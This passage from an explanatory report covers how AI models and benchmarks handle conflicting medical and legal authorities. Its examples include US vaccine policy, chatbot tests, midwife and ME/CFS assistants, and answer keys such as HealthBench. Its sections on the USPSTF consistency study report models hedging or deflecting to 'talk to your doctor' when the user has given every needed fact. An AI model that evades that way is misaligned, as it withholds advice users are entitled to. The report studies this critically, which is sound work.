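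Many states now rely on the AAP rather than federal advice for childhood vaccines, according to News From The States, which cites the health research organisation KFF. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicts that this trend will limit the effect of the August order. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California has let a group of states proceed with a lawsuit over the cuts. The states argue that the changes could raise their healthcare costs and force them to amend laws that refer to federal recommendations.

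States still decide what schools require. The August order directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that limit exemptions, and the Justice Department could pressure states that allow few exemptions, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). The legal requirements for a parent in New York could therefore change even if no medical body changes its advice.

### What two chatbots did

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a site with a chatbot that answers from official government sources. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the site was developed with the help of Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The site is an example of a deploying organisation naming the authorities a chatbot may use.

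The next day Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked the chatbot 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics, and it got some right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A chatbot with only those sources would have trouble detecting an error like the one on the CDC's autism page, because they don't include the medical societies that would contradict it.

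Restricting the America.gov chatbot to official sources didn't guarantee answers that the government liked. At launch it contradicted the president on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits. It then stopped answering some political questions, which Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, attributes to the White House. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it continued to debunk some of the president's other claims. Official sources disagree with each other, so a model told to use only official sources still has to rank them. The episode also shows how quickly the organisation in charge can narrow what users can ask.

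*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test that University of Pennsylvania researchers ran in October, when the state had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, gave the CDC's two-dose schedule and rejected a link with autism.

The researchers then pressed the model to help a parent refuse the vaccine. When they asked for arguments to take to a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, it promised to separate real side effects from findings that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but listed no papers. It did find a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children.

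These are mostly good answers, but they don't show how ChatGPT ranks authorities. Measles stayed on the CDC's shorter list, so the CDC and the AAP both recommended the vaccine throughout. A researcher could test the ranking by asking ChatGPT about rotavirus or hepatitis B both before and after the March ruling.

### The ranking rules applied to the rotavirus vaccine

The table applies the eight rules to the parent of a healthy two-month-old. "Routine" means doctors should recommend the vaccine without waiting for a special reason.

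| Rule | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force (the federal recommendation in effect) | Decide with a doctor | Routine |
| Authority the user names | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Authority the deploying organisation names (federal sources only) | Decide with a doctor | Federal documents conflict |
| Local before foreign | No answer: both bodies are American | No answer, unless the state has its own advice |
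| Newest | Changes with each publication | Changes with each publication |
| Strongest evidence | Routine | Routine |
| Most cautious | Routine, if the disease is the greater danger | Same |
| Majority | Routine among American medical societies | Same |

Under the rule of legal force, the answer changed twice in ten weeks, in January and again on 16 March, without any corresponding change in the evidence about rotavirus. That is acceptable for a question about coverage, because coverage can change overnight. For a question about the baby's health, the rule would give two families different advice because their babies were born a few weeks apart.

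Choosing the newest document is even less reliable. On 12 August 2026, the newest might have been the executive order, which had no power to change the schedule, and five days later it might have been the AAP's updated page for parents.

The cautious choice is clear here because the two risks differ so much in size. Before the vaccine, rotavirus put more than 50,000 young American children in hospital each year. The vaccine causes a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one in every 20,000 to 100,000 babies, or about 36 to 180 cases a year if all 3.6 million babies received it.

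Many societies objected to the August order, but they largely rely on the same studies and on one another's expertise. The majority's agreement therefore adds some weight to the evidence, but less than the same number of independent confirmations would.

Splitting the question into its three parts mostly removes the conflict. The evidence supports the rotavirus vaccine for the baby's health, and both the AAP and the restored federal schedule recommend it. The doctor should still check for the few conditions that make it unsafe. The parent's legal duty depends on the state's rules. School requirements generally leave out this vaccine, which doctors give only in the first eight months of life, though some child care rules include it.

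Advice about coverage goes out of date soonest. Science News reports that insurers promised to pay until the end of 2026 for vaccines that had been recommended before September 2025. From January 2027, coverage will depend on what the law requires, which follows the restored schedule for as long as that schedule stands. The Vaccines for Children programme has no such grace period, because it must follow the panel's current recommendations. If a reconstituted panel voted against routine rotavirus vaccination and the CDC adopted the change, a model would need to update its answer about who pays, even if its medical advice stayed the same.

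## Whether to tell the user that authorities disagree

Once a model has chosen a rule, it must decide how much to tell the user about the others. Suppose our 45-year-old in Leeds asks whether a blood pressure of 134/84 requires tablets. The model can answer in four ways.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| One rule, no label | You don't have high blood pressure and don't need tablets. Keep up healthy habits and have it measured again within five years. |
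| One rule with a scope label | In England, under the NICE guideline as updated in February 2026, you don't have high blood pressure and don't need tablets. Keep up healthy habits and have it measured again within five years. |
| One rule plus a note of disagreement | The second answer, followed by: American guidelines would call this stage 1 hypertension, because their threshold is 130/80 instead of 140/90. Most other countries use 140/90. |
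| Positions side by side | England (NICE, 2026): not hypertension. No tablets; measure again within five years. United States (AHA/ACC, 2025): stage 1 hypertension. Improve diet and exercise for three to six months, then start tablets if the pressure is still 130/80 or higher. |

The first three answers lead to the same action. The fourth leaves the choice to a reader who may not know that doctors in Leeds follow NICE. An evaluator with a single reference answer may also not know how to mark the fourth answer.

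### Reasons to mention the other rule

Patients can't choose between treatments if they hear about only one. The American and European committees weighed the benefits and harms of blood pressure treatment differently, and a patient may have a view on that trade-off too. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), it limited that duty to alternatives the doctor judges reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports the judgement. So a doctor in Leeds needn't go through the American guideline with every patient whose blood pressure is 134/84. The same limit is sensible for a model, although neither case was about software.

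A note can also help the user catch a wrong assumption. Someone in Dublin who reads "under UK law, four weeks' notice" can see that the country is wrong but may think Irish law is much the same. Adding that the Irish minimum is two weeks shows them that the mistake matters.

The third reason is honesty about uncertainty. Models can make weak recommendations sound firm, as GPT-5.2 did with European ones. Disagreement between expert bodies is one sign that the evidence leaves room for judgement, but an imperfect one, because countries also disagree when their costs differ or a drug isn't sold in one of them. In those cases the model should give the actual reason, so the user doesn't mistake the disagreement for scientific doubt.

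### Whether conflicting advice confuses people

The main objection to disclosure is that it confuses people, and experiments give this objection some support. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 British and American adults to imagine buying a new medicine after reading two bloggers. For one group, both bloggers said that 30–70% of patients improve. For the other group, one blogger said 30% and the second said 70%.

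People who saw the disagreement rated the bloggers' credibility at 21 out of 100, compared with 39 in the first group. They valued the medicine about as highly as one with a known 34% chance of working, compared with 44% in the first group. These differences are 0.84 and 0.64 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large and medium.

Distrust can spread to advice that nobody disputes. In *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021) ran a three-stage experiment with 2,716 people. In the first two stages, participants saw health news and social media posts, but only some saw conflicting findings. In the third, everyone saw advertisements for healthy habits that scientists agree on. Those who had seen the conflicting findings resisted the advertisements more and viewed the habits less favorably.

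A model also can't count on a note about the disagreement to make people check. *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes the opposite effect.

The best argument for telling the user is that many users will come across the other rule anyway. *Conflicting health information*, a review, cites studies in which 18–80% of patients had received conflicting information about medicines. In *Multiple Information Sources and Consequences of Conflicting Information About Medicine Use*, a multinational survey of pregnant women and new mothers, 23% of those who had used more than one source said the information conflicted. The figure was 17% for women with two sources and 28% for women with four or more. Leaving out a disagreement may therefore only postpone the confusion, and the user may then wonder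 why the model omitted it.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people learn of a conflict later. 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was 50–70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the most reliable research had found it was nearer 40%.

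At first the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the new research, trust and willingness each fell 0.34 standard deviations further in the group that had read the confident announcement. The test slightly favoured the cautious announcement, because 40% is closer to the bottom of the range than to 60%. It also concerned one official's uncertainty, not a disagreement between two authorities. But admitting uncertainty didn't lower trust or willingness at the start, which counts against the usual reason for hiding it.

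#### Whether an explanation helps

The wording of the note probably matters a lot. Allen, Bluethmann and colleagues (2013), in *Women’s responses to changes in U.S. preventive task force’s mammography screening guidelines*, held focus groups with 77 women in the Boston area. The US Preventive Services Task Force had recently changed its recommendation to routine breast screening every two years from age 50. Most of the women hadn't heard of the change, and they suspected that insurers or doctors wanted to save money. The Task Force says it doesn't consider cost, so a sentence on its actual reasons might have helped.

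A general explanation of how science works seems to help. In *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023), researchers gave some of 1,604 American adults a short message about the process of scientific discovery before showing them conflicting health news. All three versions of the message made people less inclined to argue against the science. The researchers didn't test an explanation of why two particular bodies disagree, which a model would need to give.

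Stating the sources' credentials also helps, but it did not reduce the effect of conflict in a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, with 195 people. Conflict lowered the credibility of two doctors from 62 to 51 and that of two people with no stated occupation from 49 to 38. In a third experiment, participants rated two conflicting sources at 39, then at 55 after learning that both were doctors. That matched the rating they had given to two agreeing sources of unknown occupation, but two agreeing doctors would probably have scored higher.

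All these experiments may overstate the harm of telling users that official standards disagree. The bloggers disagreed about a single fact, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Britain and Ireland can set different notice periods without either being wrong, and a note that makes this clear may do less damage to trust.

There seems to be no published experiment on how people react when an AI model tells them that two official standards differ. The closest is *First Impressions* (2026), in which people read an AI summary and user reviews. When the summary and reviews agreed, 89.3% of participants said they had enough information, compared with 80.6% when the two conflicted. The summary didn't mention the conflict, so the study shows only that people notice a conflict and want to know more.

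### Emergencies, false balance and convenient authorities

In an emergency, a paragraph on what other countries do could delay treatment. The model can avoid this by giving the immediate steps first and mentioning any disagreement afterward. This works in most cases because few disagreements between guidelines affect what to do in the first few minutes.

A note can also make a lopsided disagreement look even. "Authorities differ on whether 134/84 is high blood pressure" is true but leaves out how unusual the American threshold is. The side-by-side form is especially likely to mislead in this way because it gives each position the same space. In the American vaccine dispute, it would present the CDC's page on autism as equal to the years of research that contradict it. The model can avoid this by saying how many bodies take each view and what evidence they have. The short note in the third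 form can do this in one sentence.

The last objection is that people will pick whichever authority suits them. A landlord who learns of two notice periods may prefer the shorter one. In law, the note should say which rule is binding, which leaves the landlord no choice to make. In medicine, disclosure is partly meant to let people choose according to their own priorities, and they already do. Most of the women in the Boston focus groups didn't intend to comply with the new screening advice. The objection still has some force, because a person who dislikes tablets may take a model's mention of a more lenient guideline as permission to stop taking them, even if the model said that their own doctor follows a stricter one.

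### Conflicting passages in an assistant for midwives

Some systems face this problem constantly because their developers gave them documents from many issuing bodies. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 87 documents, including guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO), NICE, British and American professional colleges, and Tanzanian and Zanzibari authorities. It passes the three best-matching passages to a small Google model, which writes an answer with citations.

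Ren tested whether models stay faithful to their sources by giving them relevant passages for 2,989 questions and using other models to flag answers that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. In 16 cases the documents were at fault because two passages gave conflicting advice, so an answer that followed one contradicted the other. The true number is probably higher, because Ren found these cases only while examining answers that had already failed.

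Ren sets out three of the conflicts in full. The last column gives a judgement on whether the documents' dates explain them.

| Question | First source | Second source | Do dates explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does active labour start? | WHO teaching modules: when the cervix has opened to 4 cm | WHO Labour Care Guide: 5 cm | Yes |
| When should a woman who vomits repeat emergency contraceptive pills? | *A Book for Midwives*, from the non-profit publisher Hesperian: if she vomits within 3 hours | WHO: within 2 hours, for the same type of pill | No, the organisations differ |
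| When is a placenta retained? | WHO teaching modules: after 1 hour | NICE: after 30 minutes if staff actively managed its delivery, otherwise 60 | No, the organisations differ |

WHO published the second edition of its teaching modules in 2008, redefined active labour as starting at 5 cm in 2018, and issued the Labour Care Guide in 2020. Because WHO set both the old and new rules, the newer one replaces the older one.

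Even so, the newer rule isn't always the one a nurse needs. The question in Ren's test was when to start plotting labour on a partograph, the chart on which staff record its progress. WHO's earlier chart starts at 4 cm and the Labour Care Guide at 5 cm, so the answer depends on which chart the clinic uses. NICE still counts labour as established from 4 cm, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists puts the start of the active phase at 6 cm.

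The other two conflicts are narrower than they look. The two contraception rules differ only for a woman who vomits between two and three hours after taking the pills. The two placenta rules differ only between 30 and 60 minutes after the birth, and only if staff actively managed the delivery of the placenta.

Ren leaves open whether the assistant should prefer the local protocol, prefer the most recent one, show both with their sources, or flag the conflict to the nurse. Ren thinks clinicians should judge whether the differences matter clinically. Under its standing instructions, the assistant should prefer locally available treatments and have nurses confirm doses against the local protocol, but there is no rule for conflicting passages. Ren's planned field study didn't go ahead, so there is no evidence yet of what nurses would do with a notice that protocols conflict.

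### A registry of known conflicts

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) takes the third of Ren's options and flags the conflict. The system answers questions about myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms much worse. Guidelines conflict sharply on its treatment. In 2021 NICE reversed its advice and told doctors not to offer graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity. IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates treatments, interpreted the same large British trial differently and found some short-term benefit from treatments that NICE had turned against.

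Most systems leave the model to notice such conflicts for itself. Chen instead wrote them into a registry, a text file that an editor can update without retraining the model. It covers four topics: graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy, the criteria for diagnosis, and the name of the disease. When a question comes in, the system works as follows:

1. It compares the question with a list of trigger phrases for each topic. The lists include everyday wording such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS".
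2. If a phrase matches, it looks up the recorded position of each guideline whose passages it has retrieved.
3. If the positions differ, it instructs the model to name both sides. If they agree, it has the model report a consensus.
4. If no phrase matches, it moves passages marked as conflicting down the ranking, so that users who didn't ask about a dispute seldom see one.

In one example, a clinician asks whether doctors still recommend graded exercise. The model first answers that major guidelines no longer do, citing NICE. It then displays "Conflict detected" and a sentence on IQWiG's finding and why it differs. The citations are clickable, and a side panel shows the guideline passages. This is the approach described above as one rule plus a note of disagreement.

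To check for false alarms, Chen asked questions related to a disputed topic but not about the dispute itself, such as how a patient should pace activity, how to manage sleep, and why exertion makes symptoms worse. None of them triggered a notice. This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because Chen doesn't say how many such questions there were. Chen also describes a test that includes only guidelines opposing graded exercise, where the right response is to give a single position and no notice.

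Missed conflicts could be the bigger danger. If a patient describes graded exercise in words that aren't on the list, the system omits the notice and also ranks the conflicting passages lower, which makes the disagreement harder for the model to find.

A small Llama model judged that ARCagent's answers to questions about conflicts covered 92.5% of the points Chen had listed as necessary. Grok-4.20, the model on which Chen built the system, scored 87.6% alone and 86.2% with a simpler form of retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% without the registry. The registry clearly improved on ordinary retrieval, but its lead over the best unaided model was only about two points. Chen's main example also overstates the system's advantage. Chen writes that Grok alone treated graded exercise as an established therapy, but the printed answer rejects it, cites NICE, and leaves out only the German view.

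Whether the notice appears depends on the topic and the retrieved sources, not on where the user lives. A patient in London and one in Berlin would get the same notice, although each has a national body whose advice is the natural starting point.

### A test for disclosure

The expected-loss reasoning used earlier for guessing the country can also show when a note is worth adding. Four questions matter:

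- Could the other authority's rule be the one this user needs? Call the probability *p*.
- Would it change what the user does? Let *d* be 1 if it would and 0 if it wouldn't.
- How much harm would the wrong rule do? Call this loss *L*.
- Could the user put the mistake right after reading the note? Call the probability *u*.

Without a note, the expected loss is *p* × *d* × *L*. A note removes the share *u* of that loss but has a cost of its own, *k*, in reading time, confusion and delay. The model should therefore add the note when:

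*p* × *d* × *L* × *u* > *k*

The terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the user needs no note about disagreement. If a woman vomited one hour after taking emergency contraceptive pills, Hesperian and WHO both tell her to repeat the dose, so *d* is 0. If she vomited after two and a half hours, they give opposite advice, and *d* is 1.

The table shows how the test works for three people. The numbers are illustrative and use the same scale as before, where reading a little more counts as a loss of 1 point.

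| User and question | *p* | *L* | *u* | Benefit of a note | Cost, *k* | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse-midwife: when do I start plotting labour? | 40% | 10 | 90% | 3.6 | 1 | One rule plus a note |
| Patient in Leeds: do I need tablets at 134/84? | 2% | 20 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 | One rule with a scope label |
| Parent in Leeds: my child has stopped breathing | 2% | 5 | 10% | 0.01 | 50 | One rule, no label |

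The assistant includes a note for the nurse-midwife because her clinic could be using either chart and she can check which at a glance. "Start at 5 cm on the WHO Labour Care Guide, or at 4 cm on the older partograph" is enough. The assistant could ask her which chart she has, but a full answer takes about 43 seconds on its default setting, even on a high-end tablet, so giving both rules at once is quicker. A doctor drafting the clinic's protocol would need the positions side by side to choose between them.

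For the patient in Leeds, the American rule almost certainly doesn't apply, and a scope label is enough to handle the small chance that it does. The result changes if the patient mentions a move to Boston next month, which raises *p*, or says that an app has told them they have stage 1 hypertension. In the second case, they have already encountered the conflict, and a sentence explaining it will reduce their confusion.

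The formula counts only mistakes, so it leaves out the value of an informed choice. The model could supplement it with a test suggested by the *McCulloch* judgment, and mention an alternative when a doctor in the user's own health system could reasonably offer it. In England, tablets would rarely qualify for a low-risk patient with a blood pressure of 134/84. If the patient's local guideline describes the decision as close, the model should mention the other option, even if it is certain which country the patient is in.

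In the emergency, the child isn't breathing, and British guidelines start with five rescue breaths while American ones start with chest compressions. Either is far better than doing nothing, so *L* is small, and every second the parent spends reading delays help. The model should tell the parent to call 999 on speakerphone, give five breaths and begin compressions. It shouldn't mention the American sequence or add a scope label.

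## How evaluators choose the reference answer

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether a blood pressure of 134/84 is high, without naming a country, and the model replies "no". The evaluator will mark the reply correct if they work from the NICE guideline and wrong if they work from the American one. The answer an evaluator counts as correct is called the reference answer, and a full set of reference answers is called a key.

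To build an answer key, an evaluator collects questions, picks an authority and turns its text into expected answers. The evaluator also decides what counts as a match, such as the right letter in a multiple-choice test or a list of points that a written reply must cover. A person or another model then compares each reply with the key. Any of these steps can introduce one country's standards. For example, an evaluator who collects questions from American exams has already chosen American standards, perhaps without noticing.

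### Where keys come from

| Source of the key | Who decides what is correct | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named guideline | Its issuing body | Anyone can check the answer | Correct answers from other countries fail |
| Reference work with regional editions | The publisher's editors | One case can have a key for each region | It is one publisher's reading of the guidelines |
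| National licensing exam | The exam board | The jurisdiction is clear | Answers date from the exam, and most are multiple choice |
| Panel's judgement | The experts recruited | It covers questions that no guideline answers | It depends on where the experts trained and work |
| Rubric for missing context | The rubric's authors | It can reward asking or labelling | It may not check whether the rule itself is right |

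*GAPS* (2025) generates its marking criteria from named guidelines, and CPGBench likewise draws its recommendations from guidelines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) links each case to one NICE guideline and one article from *BMJ Best Practice*, the reference work whose regional editions Google used for its paired cases.

Translating a licensing exam can make it unclear which country's standards apply. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) lists the main Japanese medical tests, several of which are translations from English. The developers of one translated test removed questions that didn't suit Japan. Without that step, a test in Japanese can still mark answers by American rules. Locally written tests, such as the Kenyan one described in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary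 healthcare vignettes*, avoid this problem, but they are unevenly spread. Among 39 medical benchmarks, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* counts 13 from North America, 12 from Asia and 5 from Europe.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points. For the 134/84 question, a reply might earn 6 points for stating the country or asking about it and 4 for giving the right threshold for that country, and lose 5 for presenting one country's rule as universal. "You have stage 1 hypertension" would score −5 out of 10. "Under American guidelines, you have stage 1 hypertension" would score 10. The rubric's writer decides how many points asking earns, so "Which country do you live in?" would score 6, although it may be the most useful reply of the three.

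### One model, two keys

A hypothetical test has 100 cases in which the patient's country is known. The American rule and a second country's rule give the same answer in 70 cases and different answers in 30. A model always uses the American rule and applies it correctly 90% of the time.

| Cases | Number | Correct on the US key | Correct on the other country's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both countries | 70 | 63 | 63 |
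| Different answers | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 63 |

The model gets the American rule wrong in three of the 30 cases where the two countries' rules differ. If all three of those answers happen to be right in the other country, its score there would be 66% instead of 63%.

A second model might apply whichever country's rule the case calls for, also with 90% accuracy, and so score 90% on both keys. An evaluator who has only the American key would rank the two models as equals, though the first fails every foreign case on which the countries differ. Averaging the scores on the two keys doesn't expose the problem either, because a model that is mediocre everywhere could also average 76.5%, as the first model does.

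The size of the drop depends on which cases the evaluator picked. If the answers differed in only 10 of the 100 cases, the first model would score 81% on the foreign key. A high score on that key can therefore mean that a model adapts well or that the test contains few questions whose answers differ.

### A key from one American panel

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, took their reference answers from a single issuing body, the US Preventive Services Task Force. They used all 142 recommendations on its website on 13 May 2025. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a question from the perspective of a person the recommendation covers, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm. The main prompt included a statement that the user wanted only "non-binding,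 hypothetical advice".

The researchers tested 35 models, 28 in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three tested in both rounds. GPT-4.1 mini checked twice whether each reply matched the recommendation, and the main results exclude replies for which the two checks gave different results.

The models' match rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.9% in 2025 and from 50.4% to 87.8% in 2026. The table shows six of the 2026 models under three kinds of prompt.

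| Model | With the "non-binding" wording | Question alone | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% | 80.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | 87.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 71.0% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.4% | 43.3% | 64.3% |

The paper reports that dropping the "non-binding" wording left the top score unchanged at 87.8%. However, a different model earned that score each time. Removing the few sentences around the question was enough to swap the top two models.

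#### How much hedging explains

Johnson and Gaissmaier conclude that models departed from the Task Force mainly because they avoided definite statements. GPT-4.1 mini also sorted the replies by type, and it classed 98% of the 2025 replies and 85% of the 2026 replies as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for more information. This category is very broad, since a reply can fall into it just for saying "talk to your doctor".

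Their own results make hedging look less important. When the researchers removed the "non-binding" wording, the share of hedged replies fell from 85% to 51%, but the overall match rate rose only from about 68% to 70%. If hedging caused most of the mismatches, the match rate should have risen much more.

The Task Force's grades explain the mismatches better. It gives an A or B to services it recommends, a C to those that doctors should offer selectively, a D to those it advises against, and an I where the evidence is insufficient. In 2026, the models matched 83–95% of recommendations with the first four grades but only 41% of those with an I. I statements make up 58 of the 142 recommendations, so at these rates they account for about three-quarters of all mismatches.

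Some of those mismatched answers may be sound advice from another body. The Task Force finds too little evidence to recommend for or against routine autism screening in toddlers whose parents and doctors have no concerns. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the country's main society of children's doctors, recommends screening all children at 18 and 24 months. A model that tells a parent to have a toddler screened is following the Academy's advice, but its answer counts as wrong under this key.

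When the researchers instead asked for a grade on the Task Force's own scale, the best two models matched 94%. The researchers suggest that having to give a grade stops a model from equivocating. Unlike the ordinary questions, the grading prompt also specified whose standard to use, which could explain much of the improvement.

#### When hedging is an error

Hedging is an error when the user has supplied every fact needed to apply the rule and the relevant bodies agree. Claude Opus 4.8 opened its answer about syphilis screening in pregnancy with a clear yes, cited the Task Force's A grade and suggested discussing the details with an obstetric provider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a question about breastfeeding counselling, which has a B grade, by listing the benefits and then leaving the decision to the user's "personal breastfeeding goals". The grader accepted both replies as matches, although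 only the first gives the user the recommendation.

A reference answer is too narrow when a conditional answer would be more accurate. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that healthy adults start bowel cancer screening at 45, but England's screening programme starts at 50. If a healthy 46-year-old asks whether to be screened and hasn't said where they live, the best reply gives both ages and names both countries. A grader with only the American answer may well mark that reply down.

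An evaluator can distinguish appropriate hedging from evasion by noting in advance which questions lack a necessary fact, then recording whether each reply commits to an answer and whether that answer is right. Hedging is appropriate when a question lacks a necessary fact and evasive otherwise.

Johnson and Gaissmaier leave open whether the Task Force is the right standard for a language model and cite research showing that countries often disagree about preventive care.

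### HealthBench and the judgement of doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is probably the best-known answer key built on a panel's judgement. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 doctors across 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

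Two of HealthBench's seven themes are directly relevant to jurisdiction. "Context seeking" (594 conversations) tests whether a model notices that important information is missing and asks for it. "Global health" (1,098 conversations, the largest theme) tests whether it adapts to local diseases, resources and practice. GPT-4.1 scored 0.377 on context seeking and 0.398 on global health, compared with 0.479 overall.

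HealthBench recruited doctors from 60 countries, but that doesn't give it an answer key for each country. *GAPS* objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence, so a reader can't tell whether a criterion comes from a guideline or who issued that guideline. Kenyan researchers have criticised HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion, its Western clinical assumptions and its neglect of tropical diseases. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they have proposed a replacement based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but haven't yet run it.

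To check how well HealthBench fits Japan, Hisada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each conversation and its criteria as usable there, usable with changes, or unusable. The model classified 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria. Standards for a good answer apparently vary more between countries than patients' questions do.

The paper describes the second figure as a share of individual criteria, but the counts behind it add up to 5,000, so the model seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria. A single American hotline number could then put ten otherwise universal criteria in the "needs changes" group. Only 4% of the sets were unusable.

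#### How often the doctors agreed

OpenAI also had doctors judge whether sample replies met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. Agreement between doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the topic. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, and most often on context seeking (30%).

Doctors disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the conversation was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and on 13.2% of those in which nothing was uncertain. An unstated country is a typical example of missing information, so adding a line about where the patient lives might make the doctors' verdicts more consistent. The effect would be limited, because these categories of uncertainty explain only about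 3% of the variation in disagreement.

None of the analyses compared doctors from different countries. Nearly all cases (94%) had exactly two judges, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell whether one of them was following another country's guideline.

#### What has succeeded it

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations started by clinicians and 1,135 criteria written by doctors. A companion test, MentalHealthBench, has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages. Others have built local alternatives, such as *ClinConsensus* (2026) for Chinese practice and JHealthBench-L for Japan.

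OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's result that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the benchmark. *MDIA* (2026) warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells the models tested on it. Even without cheating, a company can benefit from writing the answer key, because it will naturally test the kinds of answer it has been training its models to give.

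Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria rest directly on a guideline or similar document, so the doctors on the panel were mostly passing on guidelines. This makes it more important to record the source guideline for each criterion.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) asked five models to review the criteria themselves for flaws, and counted a criterion as flawed if most of the five flagged it. By that measure, 56% of the criteria were too rigid or tested the wrong thing, and 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the question called for. These rates are rough because the five models often disagreed about which criteria were at fault.

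Dixit and Hosseini also tested criteria that give full points for "at least one of the following". They split each criterion into separate items, divided the points among them and graded the same replies again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, but the ranking of six models didn't change. They recommend writing separate items, but that would be a mistake wherever the list contains alternatives. When a rubric lists the American and English thresholds as alternatives, a reply that gives either one deserves full marks. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a rubric's author may have intended to give full points for any one item.

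### Marking an unprompted American answer

WildSEEK instead marks whether a reply assumes a United States context without a reason. Ceron and colleagues set out the criterion in three steps.

First, the grader looks for a sign of jurisdiction in the question. The name of a country or state counts, and so does a national form, programme or institution, such as a W-2 or the NHS. Dollars count only if the user clearly means US dollars. If the question contains no such sign, the jurisdiction is unknown.

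Second, the grader looks for American defaults in the reply, such as naming an American regulator as the main authority, giving dollar amounts as universal, or treating American licences, employment law or professional standards as normal everywhere.

Third, the grader scores the reply. If the jurisdiction is unknown, a reply that contains such a default fails unless it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. For example, "Deposits are insured up to $250,000" fails, but it passes with "In the United States" at the start. When the question points to another country, the reply should use that country's rules.

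The rubric lists "Medicare" as a sign that the user is American, but Australia's public health insurance has the same name. An Australian who asks about Medicare could therefore get an American answer that passes.

The criterion is also easy to pass. A model could add "in the US" to every answer based on American standards and never fail, but a reader in Auckland still wouldn't know the New Zealand rule. Because the criterion only measures whether a model states its assumption, an evaluator needs a separate test of whether it can supply the local rule.

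The table shows how often three models failed. Each cell gives the failure rate for factual questions, then for questions that call for analysis or advice.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 8.0% / 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% / 13.4% | 9.1% / 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% / 9.5% | 21.0% / 20.6% |

Search raised the average failure rate from about 9% to 13%. Gemini failed less often with search, but Claude's failure rate doubled. One possible reason for the overall increase is that English searches return many American pages and the model repeats their rules without naming the country, though Ceron and colleagues didn't test this.

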